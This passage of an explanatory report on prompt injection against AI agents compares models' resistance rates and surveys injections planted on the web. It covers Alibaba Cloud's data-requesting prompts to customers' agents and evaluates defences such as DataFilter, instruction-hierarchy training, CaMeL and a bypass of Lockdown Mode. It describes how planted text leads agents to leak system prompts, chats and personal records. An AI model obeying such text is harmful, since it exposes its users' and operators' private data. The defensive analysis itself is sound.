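Anthropic was more restrained, calling Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and another earlier model in resisting malicious attacks on agents. Its comparison also covers tests other than prompt injection, which may be why a fivefold improvement on one test doesn't stand out.

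OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, lists jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct injections and one in 35 indirect injections got through. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a help desk that reads strangers' tickets. If attempts were independent and each had this average chance of success, an attacker who sent 24 hostile tickets would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through.

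The rates for Fable 5 (0.41%) and GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) are not directly comparable, because the companies used different attacks in different settings, and a determined tester can make any model look worse. Both figures also combine injections with different payloads. A model might be better than average at refusing to send out a password but worse at ignoring a request to reword a summary, or the reverse, and the combined figure would not show this. A low rate for immediate attacks also does not guarantee a low rate for delayed ones, as the benchmarks of stored instructions showed.

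### Injections on the public web

Laboratory tests measure how often injections succeed once someone has planted them. To find out how often people plant them on the web, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found more through two search services for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387.

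The researchers then sorted the injections by their apparent purpose. One injection could have several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
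| Steal data | 13 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the injections were attempts to steal data. Of these 13, nine were requests for the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, and four were requests for other secrets. Their likely targets were customer-support agents and agents that carry out tasks, which are also the most likely to have access to private data.

In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own pages, mostly to confuse, deter or expose the software that copies those pages. Visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human readers, so hidden text is a sign that someone is addressing a machine, but not that they intend to steal anything.

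Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following it 8.0% of the time when they received a page as plain text, without the markup that showed where text was hidden.

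When the models received the complete server response, they followed only 0.2% of the injections, partly because 25.8% of these runs ended in an error when pages were too long for some models. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

The 1.6% reflects everyday conditions better than a rate for attacks refined by researchers, because it concerns text that people had actually published. It is weak evidence about leaks, though, because the sample probably contained very few attempts at theft, and the models were writing summaries, with no access to private data and no tool for sending it.

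Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, warnings to AI visitors and a few commands meant to delete a reader's files. It also found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data. Most of these were crude, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

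The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, and the category includes vandalism as well as theft. If the initial count was small, a handful of new pages could produce a rise of that size. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. This forecast is reasonable, but it rests more on those reasons than on the 32% rise.

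Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, found the same injection templates on several domains and inferred that the people behind them were using organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Reused wording is weak evidence of organisation, because website owners who copy a joke or an anti-scraping notice from each other would leave the same pattern. In the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, and the most common one, on 373 hosts, was only an instruction to produce meaningless output.

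These surveys give only a lower limit on activity, and they cover only public web pages. A search for known phrases misses instructions that read like ordinary business correspondence, which is how OpenAI describes the most effective real attacks. A hostile website can also show its instruction only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page. Most importantly, Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes, support tickets or company documents. EchoLeak and ReLeak both started with an email, so neither survey would have detected criminals using either method, even if they had used it every day.

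### Alibaba Cloud's requests for customers' data

The source of one real-world attempt is known. In December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud admitted that its service had returned instructions meant for its customers' AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A developer had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool, which lets software manage rented servers and databases. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to fail, and instead of the usual answer the agent received a long English text asking for information about the developer's computer and the agent's own work.

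The data requested included:

- the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the developer's code;
- the name and model of the agent;
- the location of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and permitted tools.

The service didn't need any of this to answer the requests. An agent that complied would have sent the data in a message to an address given in the text. The developer supplied nothing and never contacted that address. No agent is known to have complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

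The developer's checks suggest that the text came from the company's own systems rather than a tampered copy of the tool. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's domain, and the same response appeared in a different program. But all of these checks came from one person's machine, and another user of the forum couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The company's admission is stronger evidence than these checks.

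Alibaba Cloud called the text a security measure. It said that an agent's frequent requests had triggered a rule against automated abuse, and that it wanted the details to tell suspicious traffic from normal use. The Hacker News points out that this doesn't explain why the text also came back in response to a single request. Earlier heavy use may have flagged the developer's setup, but nobody has confirmed that. The company says it will now act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and will no longer return such measures as prompts.

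Even if the motive was good, the text asked for the agent's operating instructions, which can contain its owner's business rules. A customer who asks a cloud service for a list of servers has not agreed to hand those over. The text also came from a supplier the customer had chosen to trust, over a genuine connection to that supplier, so advice to keep agents away from unfamiliar websites would not have helped.

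The case also casts some doubt on the count of 13 thefts. Khodayari and colleagues classed injections by purpose, so they could easily have counted a request like Alibaba Cloud's as an attempt to identify AI visitors, which they treat as defensive. That category includes 598 "honeypots", which tell an agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Most of these probably ask for much less than Alibaba Cloud did, but an agent that obeys one still sends a signal its user never asked for, with contents chosen by the website's owner.

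### From attempts to confirmed losses

The published Copilot, Rovo and Slack cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the vendors that commented on real-world exploitation said they knew of none. The web surveys and the Alibaba Cloud case document attempts by people who were not testing a product for its owner. None of this evidence includes a victim whose data is known to have been stolen through prompt injection.

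Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The average implies that some organisations have attributed breaches to injection, but without the number of incidents and the method of attribution, it can't show how common such breaches are. It also doesn't show how much of the cost came from stolen data, so multiplying it by a laboratory success rate to estimate a company's expected loss would be a mistake.

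Confirming a loss is difficult because a successful injection can leave little evidence, as the Copilot cases showed. A company that discovers a competitor has its supply contract would probably suspect an employee or a stolen password first. To trace the leak to an injection, it would need a record of what the model read as well as what it sent.

A company could remove part of this difficulty by planting fake credentials, like those in the Dragos investigation, in the mailboxes and document stores its assistants search. If someone used one, the company would know that data had leaked, though it would still have to find out whether an injection, an employee or an intruder was responsible.

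## Defences and what they stop

Planted credentials reveal a leak only after it has happened. To prevent one, the payroll firm can clean the stranger's ticket before the model reads it, choose a model trained to ignore instructions in tickets, control which data may go into which tool calls, or restrict what leaves the system.

### Filtering the incoming text

Filters depend on software being able to tell an injected instruction from ordinary text by its content. The simplest filters are detectors, which reject any text they classify as an injection. But business documents often contain legitimate instructions. AgentDojo, for example, includes an email with a to-do list. If a detector rejects that email, the agent can't do the work.

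In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by also giving the filter the user's request. DataFilter is a small language model that reads the request and the outside text, then copies out the text, omitting any instructions that aren't part of the task. The main model works from the cleaned copy. An operator can put DataFilter in front of any model, including a commercial one they can't retrain.

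To train the filter, the researchers took about 19,000 ordinary requests with accompanying text and inserted a request from one example into the text of another. The filter learned to reproduce the original text. They left some examples unchanged so the filter would also learn to leave harmless text alone. None of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against a version trained without access to the user's request, but that version also deleted many instructions the user needed.

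These are results on AgentDojo for DataFilter and some alternatives. GPT-4o was the main model in the tests with fixed attacks.

| Defence | Highest success rate, four fixed attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 100% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 35.7% | 71.1% | 94% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 32.1% | 77.3% | 99% |
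| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 21.8% | 82.5% | 95% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 83% |

DataFilter worked very well against fixed attacks and added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. It stopped only 17% of attempts in the adaptive attack, in which a strong language model with full knowledge of the defence kept rewriting the injection. Wang and colleagues call this attack an unrealistic but useful worst case.

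An attacker with much less information can also get past filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use and learns only whether an injection worked. In its adaptive attack, a language model revised each injection six times. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, a fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time against DataFilter, and the adaptive attack succeeded 33.4% of the time. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. Against PIGuard, a detector, the success rate rose from 0.0% for the fixed attack to 28.0% for the adaptive one. PIGuard also stopped the agent from completing between a quarter and half of its ordinary tasks.

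Even the 12.6% is far higher than anything Wang and colleagues measured with fixed attacks, though the teams used different main models and task selections.

Ma and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. "Change my address", followed by the new address, leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a file leaves the amount and the recipient open, and a request to do everything on a to-do list leaves open what to do at all. For requests like the last, the adaptive attack beat the three strongest filters on GPT-4o-mini in 46% to 54% of cases. For fully specified requests, its success rate against PIGuard was 17.3%. An injection in a to-do list can look like just another item. Help desks are vulnerable to this because the ticket usually determines what needs doing.

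Filters have also failed in a real product. In August 2026, SC Media reported that planted text had evaded the safeguards on Grok, Elon Musk's assistant, and that Grok was still leaking users' data two months after researchers disclosed the flaw.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's ranking of roles, with the operator at the top and tool results at the bottom, is useful only if the model keeps to it under attack. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the possible responses. Let B₀ be the set of all responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

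Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role's instructions can further narrow the set of allowed responses, but the model ignores a role's instructions if they would rule out every remaining response. If the operator forbids sending pay records to outsiders and a ticket contains a demand for them, no response satisfies both, so the model follows the operator's rule.

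The rule applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose the operator did not forbid looking up a second client, and the support worker has asked only what the ticket is about. A response could summarise the ticket and also fetch the haulage company's records, so the instructions don't conflict. The model also has to recognise that the sentence in the ticket is information and not an instruction for it. The same text can be either, depending on the conversation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email that is only information in one conversation but in another amounts to an instruction to share project details outside the organisation.

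OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and receives a reward for good ones. The tasks were deliberately easy. In one, the operator's message tells the model to keep a PIN secret, and a short program checks whether the PIN appears in the response. A second model writes an attack as a lower-ranked message, tests it against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it, so the attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves. Other tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model gets no reward for refusing them. Without these tasks, it could have learned to refuse everything that mentions a password.

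| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, score for resistance | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, score for resistance | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Human attackers' success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers provide the most useful evidence here because they could adapt. OpenAI paid 127 people, with a bounty for successful attacks, and let them revise their attempts as often as they liked. They made more attempts against the trained model, averaging 52 per task compared with 33, but succeeded about a third as often. When a second copy of the model checked each response, their success rate fell further, to 7.1%. But they attacked the simple training tasks rather than an agent with a mailbox, so these rates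 don't carry over to a real assistant.

The 100% score means only that the model resisted every attack in a fixed set. An attacker model trained against the finished version succeeded steadily more often as its training went on. The defence did not lower the model's scores on science and mathematics questions, but people liked the model's answers slightly less.

Larger current models still fail sometimes. GPT-6 Sol failed on about one in 35 indirect injections. Ranking instructions also can't help when hostile text has the same rank as the user's own, as it did in CoSnitch. It does little against a false fact, such as a wrong product number in an agent's memory, because the fact contains no instruction to rank.

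### CaMeL and the flow of data

Another approach is to assume that a model will sometimes follow instructions in hostile text, and to try to prevent harm when it does. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one with tools and a second, without tools, to read all outside text so that the first never receives it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, builds on this idea. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

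Suppose an employee tells the workplace assistant to send the delivery schedule to the address in the supplier's last email.

1. A planning model reads the request and the list of tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address, fetches the schedule and sends it to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It passes the email to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The planning model never receives the email or the address.
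3. The software attaches labels to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The address inherits the email's label because it came from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy doesn't permit sending the schedule to this address, the software refuses or asks the employee.

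If a stranger uses the email to plant an instruction to search the mailbox for passwords, no search runs, because the program doesn't contain one and the email can't add it. If the instruction instead gets the reading model to return the stranger's address, the program runs as planned, and only the policy check prevents the leak. Willison's original proposal had no such check, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding the gap.

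A simple policy allows the program to send a value v to a recipient r only if

r ∈ Readers(v)

For this to work, labels have to carry over when the program combines values. If c is made from a and b, a cautious system sets

Sources(c) = Sources(a) ∪ Sources(b)

Readers(c) = Readers(a) ∩ Readers(b)

A summary of the supply contract and the canteen menu is then as restricted as the contract.

### What CaMeL costs

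Two research teams with competing systems have run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks, but ran them both with and without the policy checks. Its figures below combine results from two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, and include only the attacked runs that finished.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
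|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Banking, policy checks on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (37.5%) |
| Banking, policy checks off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (68.8%) |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped all but five of the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would not normally include. The policy checks stopped the remaining five attacks, but with the checks on, the agent completed little more than half as many tasks. However, the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and an attacker who knew that the checks were off would probably have targeted the values that pass through the plan. The low number of successful attacks is therefore a weak argument for leaving the checks off.

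Developers of competing defences have no incentive to present CaMeL favourably, and their adaptations of it may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Ma and colleagues, who also included their own design in their comparison, reached a similar conclusion. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

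Better programming can't recover all the tasks that fail under these defences. When a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the payee's details come from untrusted text, so a strict policy must block the payment. A looser policy allows it, but if the bill is forged, the assistant pays the forger while doing exactly what the user asked. Garby and colleagues report that several independent systems encounter this case.

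CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. At the help desk, the support worker asks what a ticket is about without naming a client, so the assistant has to take the client's name from the ticket. That name would carry the ticket's label, and a policy could stop the assistant from using it to look up records, which would prevent the stranger from choosing whose data to open. But the payroll firm would have to think of this policy, write it correctly and give its support workers another way to name the client. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that anything requiring users to think about security policies makes him nervous.

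### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that, with its checks on, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks using GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 18 with the same model. Before Randori reads any outside text, its planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data, such as paying the amount stated in a bill. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user had asked the agent to pay as a file directed. When the researchers removed the planning model's ability to approve such uses, that attack failed, but the agent completed fewer tasks. A planning model that approves too freely would undo much of the protection.

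A program can reveal a secret through which of its branches it runs, and CaMeL's labels missed some cases of this. Garby and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their own software enforces its labels, but the proof doesn't show that the data sources are labelled correctly.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its programs in a version of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program in which classified data could reach a function that sends it out. The compiler checks each program before it runs, so a rejected program can't leak anything. Garby and colleagues report that this system, TACIT, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

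CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that three agents that each run CaMeL can leak data together even though none of them breaks its own rules. In their example, a database of job applicants contained an instruction from an outsider. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a notification agent. CaMeL treats a request as trusted, so the notification agent added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

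The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so that a summary can't arrive as part of a request. In their tests on five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the boundary between agents, which an attacker who knew about it would target. The tests also ran without security policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the plan. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

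Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't predict what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Outside text can't add a branch, but it can influence which one the program takes, so more branches give an attacker more chances to steer the program.

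Less strict designs offer a weaker guarantee but leave the agent more useful. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, but it can update those limits while the agent works. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points and failed to stop 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Such a design may be a better choice than a stricter one for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but hardly for one that opens payroll records.

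### Closing the way out

Controls on outgoing channels are meant to keep data from leaving even if a planted instruction has worked. The main ones are allowlists of the sites an application may contact, limits on what the interface loads automatically, and human approval.

An allowlist is easy to set up and blocks requests sent directly to an unlisted server. It fails when a listed site forwards the data, as Bing did in SearchLeak, or when an outsider takes over a listed domain, as researchers did with one on Salesforce's allowlist. Odersky and colleagues add that such rules apply to one step at a time. An agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one, and no rule about sites or commands connects the two steps, as CaMeL's labels are designed to do.

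If the interface doesn't load external images automatically, data hidden in an image's address isn't sent unless the user clicks. The drawback is that the assistant can't show images from the web in its answers. This defence would have stopped the browser from automatically sending data in EchoLeak, but it would not have stopped the ReLeak route through generated files, which didn't involve the browser.

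Asking a person to approve each outgoing message can stop almost any leak if the person can see what is being sent and where, and checks both. A request to open a web page is easy to approve by mistake when private data is buried in a long address. People also stop reading approval prompts they see all day. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Approval therefore works best for rare, serious actions, such as changing Maria Keller's bank details, and worst for actions an assistant takes fifty times a day.

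In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that combines several such limits. It reduces the outgoing requests that could carry a conversation's contents to an attacker, and users lose some of the tools that depend on them. Its protection depends on the limits holding in every feature of the application.

According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through another part of the ChatGPT application. An outsider could supply the hostile content in a crafted prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. The attack could access the user's chat messages and send them out through a window that Lockdown Mode's limits didn't cover. In the desktop application, the user didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September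 18, 2026, about seven weeks before the report appeared.

The people most exposed were those who had turned on Lockdown Mode to protect sensitive data and may have trusted ChatGPT with more of it as a result. The setting still helped against every route it restricted.

### Better models or tighter limits

Researchers and security agencies disagree about how far better models and filters can solve the problem. The argument for relying on them is that models have improved quickly. Training cut the success of determined human attackers by two thirds with little downside. In the hotel experiment, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 ignored all 56 hostile orders they received. Guo and colleagues also found extra safeguards that had helped GPT-5-Mini did much less for the trained version, and some made it less resistant and less capable. Strict data-flow control, by contrast, has left agents unable to do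 most of their work in some tests, and a company whose agents can no longer do two tasks in three will probably switch the protection off.

Britain's NCSC expects prompt injection to persist. It tells organisations to manage the remaining risk through design and operation, and to assume that, at worst, an attacker has direct access to the application's tools. The help desk, for example, comes close to letting the author of an anonymous ticket search forty clients' payroll records. According to The Record, the NCSC also objects that detectors and training are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks.

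Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) praises a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich. The researchers recommend building agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks, which makes the product less versatile but more secure.

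The best evidence for this side comes from tests in which the attacker adapts. Under such attacks, DataFilter's failure rate rose from 1.2% to 83%. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which an attacker who fully knew the defences raised success rates against many of them back above 90%. These attackers had advantages that an ordinary criminal lacks, and several of the models were old. But the attacker in *AutoDojo* had only a rented language model and a few attempts, and still got through most of the filters.

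Limits also fail, as Lockdown Mode and CaMeL's labels show, but an engineer can repair a faulty feature. A model that follows the instructions in one hostile email in 250 has no single fault to repair, and an attacker's next wording may succeed more often.

OpenAI's products suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The company has published some of the strongest evidence for training, but it also offers Lockdown Mode, which would be pointless if it expected training to stop every leak. For an application that holds other people's data, the evidence so far supports the NCSC's position. Better models reduce the number of successful attacks, and limits determine how much data each successful attack can take. An assistant that only summarises public web pages has little to leak and can reasonably rely on the model. David C advises in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises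 Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Matching defences to harms

A firm needs a combination of defences to protect against leaks, cross-tenant reads and stored injection. These include tenant isolation, which stops the model from choosing which customer's data to access, and memory partitioning, which stops one user's searches from returning another user's entries.

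| Defence | Leaks to outsiders | Cross-tenant reads | Stored injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming text | fewer, but adaptive attacks get through | fewer that start from planted text; no effect on a user's own request | can remove an instruction before the assistant saves it; likely to miss false facts |
| Training to rank instructions | fewer; misses text that arrives as the user's own | depends heavily on the model | fewer; weak against false facts |
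| Data-flow control, as in CaMeL | stops unplanned tool calls, and any transfer that a correct policy forbids | stops them if a policy covers the choice of tenant | works only if the labels stay attached to saved text |
| Allowlists, blocked loading and Lockdown Mode | close the routes they cover | don't stop the read, but may keep the data from leaving | don't remove the instruction, but may keep data from leaving when it runs |
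| Human approval | stops those that a careful person notices | only if the assistant asks before reading | only if someone reviews what the assistant saves or does later |
| Tenant isolation | limits the loss to one tenant's data | stops them if each session covers a single tenant | keeps an instruction from reaching other tenants' data |
| Memory partitioning | little effect | stops searches from returning another tenant's saved entries | stops spread through memory to other users, but not a repeat for the same user |
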